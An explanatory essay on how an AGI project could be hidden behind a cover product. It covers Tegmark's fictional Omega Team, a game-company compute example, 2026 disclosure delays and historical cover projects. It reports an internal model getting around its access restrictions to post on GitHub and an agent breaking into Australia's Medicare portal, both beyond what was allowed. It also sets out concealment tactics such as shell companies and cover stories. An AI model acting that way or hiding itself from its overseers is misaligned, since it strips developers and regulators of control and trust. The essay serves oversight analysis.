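# Hiding the development of artificial general intelligence behind a cover project

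## What would it mean to hide an AGI project behind another product?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI system that could do the whole range of human intellectual work. OpenAI says openly that it is trying to build one, but a company could also try in secret. It would hire the researchers and buy the computers it needed, then tell regulators, competitors and most of its own employees that the people and machines were for something else, such as a video game. The game would be a cover project, meaning a real or pretended product that seems to explain the hidden project's staff, spending and computers.

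Nobody has publicly documented a company hiding an AGI project behind another product. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a successful cover would leave nothing to document. The evidence has to be indirect, such as what AI companies already keep private and disguised projects in other fields.

### The terms

From here on, AGI means an AI system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. This definition comes from the AI Futures Project's essay *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. Other definitions are less demanding. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires only the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and proposes to check for them with the test batteries that psychologists use on people. OpenAI's Charter, quoted in Goldstuck's *AI is now superior to humans*, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at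 most economically valuable work".

People still disagree about whether AGI has arrived. After OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought AGI was here, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said it had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man named a definition or a test. The researchers Musser interviewed for *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* are also divided. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues that AGI came with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but already general. Ben Goertzel, who was working on AGI in the 1990s, finds that Astra does only what he could do himself, but faster.

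A company that told an official "we are not building AGI" might be lying under one definition of AGI but not another. Statements about chips, staff and test results depend much less on the definition, so an outsider who suspects a hidden project does better to ask about those.

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term in about this sense, though *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists several competing definitions, including some based on dangerousness, and the view that the phrase is simply hype. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability but sets no numerical threshold, because the boundary moves as the technology advances. Under a capability definition, a hidden model could itself be the frontier without outsiders being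 able to tell, because they can judge the frontier only by the models they know about.

Governments that want a countable measure use *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer's computers perform while training a model. Training means repeatedly adjusting the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. The unit of compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is roughly one addition or multiplication. A *compute threshold* is an amount of training compute above which a law imposes duties on the developer. Compute is an input and a poor guide to exactly what a model can do, but anyone who knows how many chips ran, how fast and for how long can calculate the compute without access to the model.

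The last term is *internal deployment*, which Kwon and Casper define in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) as making an AI system available only within the organisation that developed it. Pistillo points out in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (2025) that it can be temporary or permanent. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, but another model might never be released. When a product is released, outsiders can learn about it from customers' complaints, researchers' tests and rivals' scrutiny. Kwon and Casper stress that internal deployment produces no such signals, and that outsiders learn only what the company chooses to tell them.

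An AI model could be valuable to a company even without customers. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) expects that companies will first use the most advanced future systems internally, where one of the most valuable uses is AI research. If AI systems doing that research made AI capabilities rise very fast, known as an *intelligence explosion*, a company could gain a great deal from a model it never sold or even mentioned.

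### From confidentiality to a cover

Every technology company keeps secrets, but most of those secrets don't involve a cover project. The steps below go from ordinary to extreme. The example throughout is a video-game company with a hidden AGI team.

| Step | What the game company does | Kind of secrecy | Cover project? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secret | Says that it does general AI research, but keeps the code and methods confidential | Non-disclosure | No |
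| Silence | Never mentions that the AGI team exists | Non-disclosure | No |
| Misleading half-truth | Says, accurately, that its computers run its game, and leaves out what else they run | Deception | Yes, once the half-truth serves to explain the computers |
| Cover story | Keeps up a whole false account, with job titles, budgets and press statements to match | Deception | Yes |
| False statement to an official | Tells a regulator who asks that it trains no general-purpose models | Deception | Not in itself, but a lasting cover tends to lead here |

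The important distinction is between silence and half-truth. *Non-disclosure* means keeping information private without saying anything false or misleading. *Deception* means causing someone to believe something false, which a true statement or a staged appearance can do as well as a lie. A half-truth about the computers leaves an outsider with a wrong answer, whereas silence leaves the question open.

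A company can sometimes keep an AGI project secret just by not mentioning it. The AI Futures Project expects that, by default, the first AGI will stay a closely guarded secret for some months, known only to the leadership, the security staff and a few teams in an internal silo (a part of the company walled off from the rest). This doesn't require a fake product, especially at a company already known to train frontier models, which can simply say nothing about its newest one. A cover becomes useful when a company has resources that outsiders will notice and no ordinary reason to own them. If a game company has far more chips than games require, somebody will ask why, and the company must either give a reason or refuse to answer, which is itself informative.

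A real product probably makes a better cover than a fake one. If people actually play the game, most of what the company says about it is true, and the company only has to lie about what share of its chips and engineers the game uses. A real product also makes the third and fourth steps hard to tell apart in practice. The fifth step differs from both because someone with legal authority has asked a specific question.

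In all five steps, people hide something from other people. A separate problem arises when an AI system conceals its own abilities or aims from the company that built it. The AI Futures Project distinguishes AI training failures in which the system tries to stop its developers from noticing the fault from those in which it does not, and considers even one failure of the first kind potentially catastrophic in a very capable system. A company could hide a model that is itself candid, or publish everything it knows and still be deceived by its model. A secret project has fewer people looking for deception by the AI, but the two problems involve different evidence and remedies, and the concern here is the company's concealment.

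### The Omega Team

The clearest published description of an AGI cover project is the fictional story that opens *Life 3.0*, a 2017 book by MIT professor Max Tegmark. The magazine Nautilus published a version of the story, *The Last Invention of Man*, the same year.

In the story, a company earns its money from commercial uses of narrow AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task. A group inside the company, called the Omega Team, is trying to build general AI. Their colleagues see them as likeable dreamers who are decades from success, and the Omegas have encouraged that view because they are very close. Their system, Prometheus, is kept in an access-controlled room with no internet connection, but it has a local copy of much of the web. They have focused on making it good at one task, programming AI systems. When they start it up on a Friday, their families believe they are on a corporate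 retreat.

Prometheus begins redesigning itself at nine in the morning. By two in the afternoon, its fifth version has far surpassed the team's benchmarks. That night it starts earning money on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small clerical tasks, through thousands of accounts that the Omegas have opened in the names of invented people. They limit its earnings to about a million dollars a day because more would attract attention.

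They then need a larger business. Computer games seem the obvious choice, but a security specialist on the team talks them out of it. Games need full access to the player's machine, so the team could not keep code written by Prometheus confined, and a curious player might reverse-engineer it. They settle on a media company that sells animated series, which raise no questions about who the actors are.

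Officially, the media company buys its programmes from independent producers, mostly start-ups in poor regions. These suppliers are fake, and the Omegas have placed them in towns such as Yakutsk, which few journalists would visit. The local employees are real, but they handle marketing and administration, and they tell anyone who asks that the production team works elsewhere. When people begin to speculate that the company has strong AI, the Omegas hire spokespeople to elaborate the story and real screenwriters to make it more believable. The network of subcontractors is so complicated that most employees assume other people elsewhere do most of the work.

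The Omegas also hide their computers. To avoid renting a suspicious amount of cloud capacity, they have engineers build large data centres around the world, each owned by a shell company with no visible link to the others. The people who build and run the data centres believe they are managing ordinary commercial cloud facilities.

The story includes nearly every step in the table. The team's reputation as dreamers is a half-truth, because they really are working on general AI but let everyone misjudge how far along they are. The film suppliers are a full cover story. A later slogan at the Omegas' news channels, "The truth, nothing but the truth, but maybe not the whole truth", is a neat statement of the third step. The story mostly leaves out the fifth step. The Omegas fear that governments would shut them down or steal their code, but no regulator appears with the power to inspect a data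 centre and ask what it is computing.

How much the story can teach depends on several strong assumptions. The economist Robin Hanson lists them in his review, *Tegmark's Book of Foom*: a small team that nobody finds threatening discovers how to set off rapid self-improvement, does it without vast hardware or large sets of task data, and has no rival anywhere near it. Hanson objects that technology has mostly advanced gradually and that teams have usually held only modest leads over one another. In a passage the review quotes, Tegmark grants that there is "a major controversy" over whether such a fast rise and a single winner are likely.

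The concealment, like the plot, depends heavily on the sudden jump, because it means the riskiest stage has to stay hidden only for a weekend. After that, the Omegas have a superhuman planner to help them, and money is no longer a difficulty. Without the jump, a team would have to hide its growing need for chips and researchers for years, with only human ingenuity to keep its cover story consistent. Part of Tegmark's premise, that AI would help design better AI, has aged well. Kwon and Casper quote Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, saying that its model Claude plays a "very active role in designing the next Claude". But that work goes on at a company with enormous computing resources and several close competitors, which is much nearer to Hanson's picture than to a single team working in secret.

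### The game company

A more useful example here keeps the cover but leaves out the sudden jump. Suppose a game company owns 100,000 chips comparable to the H100, an Nvidia chip designed for AI work. (Different kinds of chips are usually compared in *H100-equivalents*, which count each chip by its performance relative to one H100.) The company says the chips run its game, including the AI models behind the game's characters. The game exists and people play it. Meanwhile, a small team uses the same chips to train a general-purpose model, and only that team and the company's leaders know. The Omegas' objection to games does not apply, because human programmers write this game and the hidden model never reaches a player's machine.

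How much training could the team do? Assume that each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and that the training run achieves 40% of that, since chips spend a good deal of their time waiting for data. Both figures are round assumptions for the example. The run lasts 90 days, which is 90 × 86,400, or about 7.8 million seconds. Then:

100,000 chips × 10^15 operations per second × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP

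A total that large makes legal thresholds relevant. However, the calculation assumes that the hidden run uses every chip for three months, which leaves none to run the game. Both projects need the same chips, so making the game more convincing slows the secret work. If the game needs half of the chips, the same training takes 180 days. If the team can use only a quarter of them for training, it takes about a year.

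The cluster is substantial but not huge by the standards of the leading developers. The Free Press Journal's *'AGI Has Arrived'* reports Huang as saying that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell NVLink72 "systems", with another 400,000 chips on the way. It is unclear whether by "systems" he meant single chips or full racks of 72. If he meant chips, OpenAI used at least as many as the game company owns, and they were of a newer and faster generation. If he meant racks, OpenAI used more than seven million chips, and another 400,000 would hardly be news, so the first reading seems more likely.

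Nobody knows how much compute it would take to produce AGI, and 3 × 10^26 FLOP may well not be enough. The example assumes only that the company is trying to build AGI. If the first model falls short, the team will want another run, probably a bigger one, and the company will have to use the game to explain those chips too.

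## How much do AI companies already keep hidden, and why might one hide more?

Unlike the game company, OpenAI and Anthropic can keep a new model private without a cover project. The information they withhold gives some idea of how much a company can already hide without deceiving anyone.

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who wrote the AI Futures Project's essay on secret AGI, guessed that three to nine months typically pass between when a frontier capability first exists and when the public hears of it. He gave no data, and the guess is hard to check because outsiders rarely find out when a capability first appeared. It also covers only the wait for an announcement, and a company can announce a model without letting the public use it. In September 2026, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, but said it was withholding it from the public for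 the time being, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

### What the public learned late

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. The model was designed to work on its own for very long periods, and customers had no access to it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, revealed that the same model had misbehaved in internal use. In one case it got around the restrictions on its outside access and posted results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, although it had been told to post them only on an internal channel. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored access for some staff. Outsiders learned of the pause several weeks after that.

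Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* estimates that OpenAI disclosed the GitHub incident at least ten weeks after it happened. The incident therefore happened around 11 May or earlier, probably before the geometry announcement, which didn't mention it. OpenAI says it quickly closed the GitHub posting, so somebody at the company knew. Ten weeks is a little less than Kokotajlo's range, but he was guessing about new capabilities, and this was bad news about a model OpenAI had already praised in public. Transformer also notes that the company had no legal obligation to publish the account.

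The Australian incident is much better documented, because a minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the sequence of events from these documents. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a review of past training and test runs. On 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare.

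The delay lasted 84 days. For up to 55 of those days, OpenAI may not have known what its agent had done. For at least 29, it knew but had not told the Australian government, a gap it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Only the second period counts as non-disclosure, because the first was a failure of monitoring. That failure is arguably more worrying, since a company can't report what it hasn't noticed.

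OpenAI had chances to mention the matter sooner. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) relays a Guardian report that Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, said OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman did not raise it when the two met in September. Six days after the email, OpenAI published six reports of misbehaving models and left this one out. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* offers the innocent explanation that OpenAI's reporting rules put cases affecting other organisations on a "Slow Track" for security reasons. OpenAI has since said that it should have shared preliminary findings earlier. The Australian government was also slow. OpenAI had written to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day, and the news took nine days to get from there to the prime minister's office.

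AI companies sometimes have good reason to delay disclosing a discovery. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency and two other federal bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI explained that their researchers had found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models, according to Raw Story's *'Take this seriously'* (2026). Publishing a flaw before anyone can fix it helps attackers, so a few months of silence was probably right. But during those months the public had no way of knowing that AI systems could find such weaknesses. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the news, when it came out, was accompanied by a week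 of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets.

The broadest claim about the gap comes from *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published on 24 November. More than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies said that both have unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. Some people in and around the companies want to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and others want to stop training new ones.

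These sources are anonymous, and employees who are worried enough to talk to a reporter may not be typical. "Far more powerful" is too vague to convert into months. But in the replies Mills prints, the companies don't dispute the gap. OpenAI mentioned new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". According to the same article, no internal model yet surpasses people in virtually every field, so the gap it describes isn't evidence of a hidden AGI.

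Kokotajlo's guess looks reasonable, but the evidence from 2026 doesn't confirm it. The encryption discoveries fit the lower part of his range, depending on what "recent months" means. The other cases involve different kinds of delay. If a company decides never to release a model, the gap between what it has and what its customers can use has no set end.

A constant delay between internal and public models can also matter more if AI research speeds up. Suppose some measure of ability doubles every year. A public model that is six months behind then has about 70% of the internal model's ability. If the doubling time falls to two months, six months is three doublings, and the public model has only an eighth of the internal model's ability. Staff could see steady progress while everyone else saw long pauses and sudden jumps.

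The cases above all involve silence or delay. None of these reports suggests that OpenAI or Anthropic invented another purpose for its computers. Both have also advertised some of what their unreleased models can do, which a company hiding the existence of its best model would be unlikely to do. Mills mentions, for example, that an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, and credited an unreleased version of Claude.

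### Which governments see unreleased models

The US government sees more than any other government. It knew about the encryption discoveries before the public did, and in June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a framework for federal officials to vet the most advanced models for up to 30 days before their public release. O'Brien (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that the order described participation as voluntary and that officials had not finished the framework. Because the vetting is tied to a public release, officials could also miss models that a company never intends to release, which are the kind Mills's sources were discussing.

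Britain's specialist body for this work, the AI Security Institute, depends on companies for access to their models. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. It did not get access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which launched on 1 September 2026, and its director wrote to a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access. Later that month Politico reported, from unnamed sources, that the White House had asked both companies to hold new models back from the institute until US authorities had tested them. ITPro asked the companies to confirm this but had received no answer when it published *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, which makes the report more credible. If the report is right, a decision in Washington can keep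 a new model from a close ally's expert testers even when the company doesn't want to hide anything.

California requires the largest developers to report on the risks of internal use, normally every three months. The companies file these reports privately, and Transformer found that one science adviser was responsible for reviewing them. Early drafts of the law would have made the reports public, but companies fought that provision and legislators dropped it.

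Some newer arrangements may give outsiders a better view. thezvi's newsletter *AI #197*, from early December, reports that OpenAI is allowing some form of embedded evaluator, an outside assessor working inside the company with continuing access to its models and staff. OpenAI has also published the *perplexity* of its base models over time, a measure of how badly they predict text. A falling figure is a rough sign of internal progress. On 3 December the White House met the companies that had signed its voluntary AI accord, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by the end of the year.

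But all of these channels begin with a company already known to be building frontier models. The game company has not signed the accord and has no embedded evaluators, and its managers would have no reason to offer a tester a model they say they don't have.

### Why a company might go further

Staying silent is easy and mostly legal, so a company would need a strong reason to also lie. Kokotajlo expects the leaders of an AGI project to fear a public backlash, rivals who race harder to catch up, and enemies at home or abroad who might have the project shut down or slowed.

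Recent events make the fear of a shutdown somewhat more credible. In June 2026, days after unveiling two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic took them offline to comply with a government directive that blocked foreign nationals from using them. Two weeks later the government let Mythos 5 return for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. OpenAI, meanwhile, limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to customers whom the administration approved, and complained that this should not become the long-term default. O'Brien also quotes David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on technology, as saying that Anthropic's chief executive had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". An executive at another company could easily conclude that Anthropic had suffered for its candour.

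The trouble began when the companies tried to put their models on the market. A company could have avoided most of it by keeping its model internal and saying nothing. A cover project would make sense only if officials began to restrict training or internal use, or if the company expected them to.

Some leaders might instead fear nationalisation, in which the government takes over the project or the model, and so have a reason to hide from officials who could protect the company. Kokotajlo thinks that even unscrupulous leaders would tell the White House, because a president who first hears of a secret project from a whistleblower may close it, while one who already knew would probably see the whistleblower as a traitor. On this view, the most likely secret AGI project is one that a few people in the executive branch know about but Congress and the public do not. A company that fears nationalisation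 more than exposure would hide the project from the White House too, and would need a cover that could fool the whole government.

A more ordinary reason to hide a project is fear of theft. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model without paying to train it. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), relaying the Financial Times, reports that assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3 of a five-level security scale from RAND, an American research organisation. Security at that level may stop criminals but probably not the best government hackers. A company that can't keep such hackers out might hope they don't know what it has, but this is a weak defence, since Kokotajlo expects the Chinese government to find out about an American AGI project whether or not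 the public does.

Better security could make it easier to hide a project inside a company. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official quoted in the same article, says that the companies would have to isolate their systems and restrict what employees can see. Both are good precautions against spies, but they also get employees used to not knowing what other teams are doing.

A company might want to avoid the kind of backlash that followed Mills's article. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports that Democratic lawmakers called for oversight and one activist called to "Pull the plug". Anthropic's shares fell below their initial public offering price for the first time that morning, although the report doesn't establish that the article caused the fall. Secrecy is a limited remedy for such backlash, because the public anger began with employees talking about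 what their companies had kept private.

The fear that rivals would speed up is harder to assess. Kokotajlo used to think that announcing milestones would make competitors do so, but now thinks they will race about as hard as they can anyway.

### What holds companies back

AI companies have good commercial reasons to be visible, including recruitment. Researchers can choose among employers, and many want to work at a well-known company on something they can talk about. The game company would have to recruit them with advertisements about video-game characters, or tell them the truth before they had agreed to keep it secret. The pressure to be visible may weaken if AI systems take over more of the research, since the company would need fewer people and AI systems might keep secrets better than people do.

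Developers also benefit from having users. Kokotajlo concedes that an AGI project would be difficult to hide if training depended on something like millions of interactions with customers, though he expects that it won't. OpenAI says that real use of its long-running model exposed failures that its tests had missed, but the users were its own staff. A hidden team could also learn something from internal use, though more slowly and from a narrower range of tasks than with public release.

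Keeping a model private also costs a company money, because the model earns nothing directly and runs on chips that could be serving paying customers. Mills describes one way to reduce this cost. Companies could keep their most capable models internal and sell products that draw on them in fields such as science and mathematics. A company that did this openly would need no cover, but it would show that a company can make money from its best model while keeping it private.

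### Paying for a hidden project

If we assume a round price of $30,000 per chip, the game company's 100,000 chips would cost $3 billion, before any buildings, electricity or salaries. Nobody knows what the full path to AGI would cost. Simple extrapolations from past training costs can give figures from about $70 million to $2 trillion, a range too wide to plan with, but tens of billions of dollars is a plausible middle.

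Private investors have paid for projects of that size. The Channel Tunnel cost about $21 billion in today's money, and energy companies spent about $54 billion on the Gorgon gas project in Australia. OpenAI raised $40 billion in a single round in 2025. But in each case the investors knew roughly what they were buying. The leaders of a hidden project must either tell their investors the secret, which adds people who can reveal it, or deceive them about what they are funding.

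A company could reduce its need for new investors by selling weaker models while keeping its best one back. It could also let a few clients rent limited access to that model in a business where good analysis is very valuable, such as quantitative trading, or it could trade on its own account. A government could fund the work, but officials would then expect to know what they were paying for. The simplest option is the one open to the game company, which can spend the profits from its game. That suits a very profitable firm with one controlling owner much better than a start-up that has to explain its spending to new investors every year.

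The first serious objection to this picture is that, if AI capabilities rise gradually, the company has to pay for the hidden model for years before it is worth much more than the models on sale. Competition makes this worse, because cheap models from other companies can already do much of the work of an expensive one, and many tasks gain little from extra intelligence. A rival that copies the leaders can get most of the benefit for a fraction of the cost.

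Scale is also a problem for a small, isolated project like the game company's. If a sudden advance is possible, the largest developers are the most likely to make it because they have the most chips and researchers. If only one or two firms could plausibly make it, oversight would be easier because governments would know which firms to watch.

The reply to the first objection is that the leaders may not need the hidden model to earn money for a while. If it speeds up their own research, they can treat it as an investment and cover expenses with revenue from the public product. Whether that works depends on how long the research takes. A company can perhaps fund six months of secrecy from its existing revenue and cash, but for five years it will probably have to raise more money.

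## How were earlier projects disguised, and how were they exposed?

The game company would have to keep up its cover for years while its hidden team needed more chips and money. Governments and companies have kept other kinds of projects secret for that long. Six of them left enough evidence to compare: the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs; the Hughes Glomar Explorer, a CIA salvage ship that posed as a mining vessel; Biopreparat, a Soviet drug organisation that developed biological weapons; and three company secrets, Volkswagen's emissions software, Uber's Greyball tool and Google's Dragonfly search project. This section compares what each cover was, whom it deceived, how many people knew, how long it lasted and what exposed it.

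### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project was too big to go unnoticed. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, it employed about 130,000 people at its peak, a workforce comparable to that of the American car industry, and had cost about $2.2 billion by the end of the war. Anyone living near the sites could see that the army was building something, so the army concentrated on hiding the project's purpose.

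Most members of Congress didn't know about the Manhattan Project either, although Congress was funding it. Robert Patterson, the Under Secretary of War, wrote in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945) that the money came out of funds for the Army Corps of Engineers and for "Expediting Production", a general wartime heading. The Secretary of War had spoken to the Speaker of the House and other leaders, and officials had described the project in vague terms to a House subcommittee in closed sessions. Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* reports that Congress authorised $800 million in 1944 through an innocuous clause whose purpose only eight legislators knew.

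By February 1945, when Patterson wrote his memo, the project had 120,000 workers and had cost $1.2 billion. Other members of Congress, whose constituents had told them about waste and expensive housing, were losing patience. The War Department had refused to let a Senate committee led by Harry Truman visit the site at Pasco, Washington. Truman gave up his inquiry after the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, spoke to him, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*. Congressman Engel, who sat on a subcommittee that approved military spending, was more stubborn and threatened an investigation. Patterson told him that this was the department's most secret and most important project, and that he himself didn't know what it was. He then recommended showing Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought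 would satisfy him "for the time being".

The project's scale attracted attention but didn't reveal what the project was. Officials could also refuse to explain because the country was at war, an excuse a game company wouldn't have.

Workers also talked. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) describes the project's official history, which records more than 1,500 leaks of classified information. Most were careless rather than deliberate. In 1943, several clergymen in the South preached sermons about the energy in uranium-235, and investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. The history attributes the secrecy that did hold mainly to patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers, and less to the threat of punishment.

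Soviet spies did much more damage. They passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material, according to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*. Two of them, the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, each supplied the design of the plutonium bomb, which the Soviet Union copied for its first test. Hall was 19 when he volunteered. The American officials running the project did not know how much had leaked. Their 1944 internal history claimed that prompt action had prevented any substantial leak, as Aftergood (2014) points out in *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*. British and American investigators identified Fuchs only in 1949, by decrypting Soviet cables.

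The secrecy therefore worked better against Congress than against the Soviet Union. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that this happened because the project's leaders cared more about avoiding political oversight at home than about stopping spies. A company that hid an AGI project could likewise keep its regulator uninformed while a foreign government learned a lot about it. The public learned of the wartime project on 6 August 1945, about three years after the army took charge, when Truman, by then president, announced the bombing of Hiroshima.

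### The Glomar Explorer

In March 1968 a Soviet submarine carrying three nuclear missiles sank in the North Pacific. The Soviet navy couldn't find it, but the United States did, and the CIA decided to lift it from a depth of 16,500 feet with a giant claw. This required a purpose-built ship more than 600 feet long, and people would naturally ask what it was for. According to the timeline in *The Glomar Explorer Program and Public Release* (Bennett, 2024), the billionaire Howard Hughes agreed in November 1970 to pretend that the ship was his. Its supposed job was to collect manganese nodules, lumps of metal-rich rock on the seabed.

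A May 1974 memo to Henry Kissinger, then Secretary of State, explained why seabed mining by Howard Hughes was a good cover. Gizmodo's *That Time The CIA And Howard Hughes Tried To Steal A Soviet* quotes it at length. Seabed mining was new and might be very profitable, but no company seemed committed to building the equipment, so nobody had a standard for judging whether the ship made sense. Hughes was rich and habitually secretive, and the press already printed a mixture of truth and fiction about him. *A Project Called Azorian* (Marine Technology News, 2025) notes that his company also had no shareholders to ask questions.

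Press coverage then made the story more convincing. The Economist announced a race for deep-sea minerals, and New Scientist reported that the ship could suck up 5,000 tons of ore a day. Some of the ship's builders believed the story too. *Submerged* (Milgrom, 2020) recounts that Chuck Cannon, an engineer who joined the hull design team, heard that Hughes was backing a manganese mine. The CIA paid its contractors through intermediaries, a practice it described in a later court case as breaking "the payor-payee chain". Estimates of the total cost range from $350 million to $800 million.

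The cover survived Soviet surveillance in July 1974, when two naval vessels watched the ship at work for almost 14 days without interfering, according to *Project Azorian* (Aid, Burr and Blanton, 2010). The Soviet naval attaché in Washington had even received an anonymous letter in late 1970 warning of a CIA hunt for the submarine. According to Marine Technology News, the Soviets thought nobody could raise a submarine from that depth and concluded that the Americans were looking for oil. This wasn't quite the mining story, but any wrong explanation was enough to protect the operation.

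Similar disbelief protected Tegmark's Omegas, but it would protect a company much less now that some industry leaders say AGI has arrived.

The claw broke during the lift and most of the submarine fell back. The CIA planned a second attempt for the following summer, but by then it was losing control of the secret. Burglars had broken into the Los Angeles offices of Hughes's Summa Corporation in June 1974, and a memo describing the project was missing afterwards. Months later an intermediary offered to sell back stolen papers for $500,000. The CIA told the FBI that the memo might be among them, the FBI told the Los Angeles police, and the police told the intermediary. On 7 February 1975 the Los Angeles Times printed a story based on talk among local police officers.

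Seymour Hersh of the New York Times had been looking into the project since at least January 1974, before the ship sailed, and the CIA's director, William Colby, had asked him to wait. Colby persuaded other news organisations to hold back as well, until the columnist Jack Anderson broadcast the story on 18 March 1975. The Soviets posted a ship at the wreck, and the White House cancelled the second attempt, according to the CIA's *The Exposing of Project AZORIAN*.

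The cover lasted a little over four years, long enough for one salvage attempt before it was exposed. Towards the end, it depended on editors keeping quiet for the sake of national security, and few editors would keep quiet to protect a game company.

### Biopreparat

The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in April 1972, banned the development and production of biological weapons. The Soviet Union joined it and then enlarged its own programme. In 1973 it created Biopreparat, officially a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. Ken Alibek, who had been Biopreparat's first deputy director for four years, told Congress in *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations* (Alibek, 1998) that Biopreparat had about 32,000 employees at 40 facilities, and that the whole programme, including its military side, involved more than 60,000 people.

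According to *Former Soviet Biological Weapons Facilities in Kazakhstan*, the network's institutes did some civilian research while also serving as a cover for the military work. The civilian research helped to recruit scientists as well as to deceive foreigners. In 1974 the defence ministry offered the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik his own laboratory, with an unlimited budget and 400 of the country's best scientists, supposedly so that Soviet microbiology could compete with the West. He discovered the laboratory's real purpose only once it was running, according to his obituary in The Guardian (2001).

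Biopreparat's senior staff lacked the clearances to learn about top-level decisions, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016). They still learned a good deal from military scientists, who talked while the two groups worked or relaxed together, so formal separation between teams evidently didn't stop colleagues from sharing information.

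Alibek describes one part of the cover that he oversaw. In the late 1980s the Soviet Union wanted a respectable reason to have smallpox at a Siberian institute that was working on it as a weapon, so it had the country's official smallpox collection moved there from a Moscow institute that did no weapons work. Officials could easily justify some of the related research because it also had a legitimate scientific purpose. But Alibek doubted that foreign scientists would believe the whole account, because the virus the programme claimed to be using for vaccine research was a poor choice for that work. Specialists can sometimes see that a project's technical choices don't suit its stated aim, even when each choice has an innocent explanation.

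In 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores, and people in the area died. Soviet officials denied that the plant was responsible, and a Russian general was still denying it in 1998. The accident gave governments that suspected a weapons programme evidence long before any defector did, but they didn't learn how big the programme was until Pasechnik defected in October 1989. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed that it was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated.

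Biopreparat's cover held for about 16 years, and the deception continued after it was exposed. American and British inspectors visited several civilian sites in 1991 while the programme was still running, and Alibek says that the Soviets covered up the evidence as best they could. Inspectors were never allowed into the military sites. Alibek defected in 1992, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme that year. Zilinskas notes, however, that senior officials under Vladimir Putin went back to calling it purely defensive.

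### Volkswagen, Uber and Google

The company cases involved much smaller secrets. From 2008 Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised the pattern of an official emissions test. The cars ran their pollution controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where they could emit up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Both the company's paperwork and the regulators' own laboratory results were therefore misleading.

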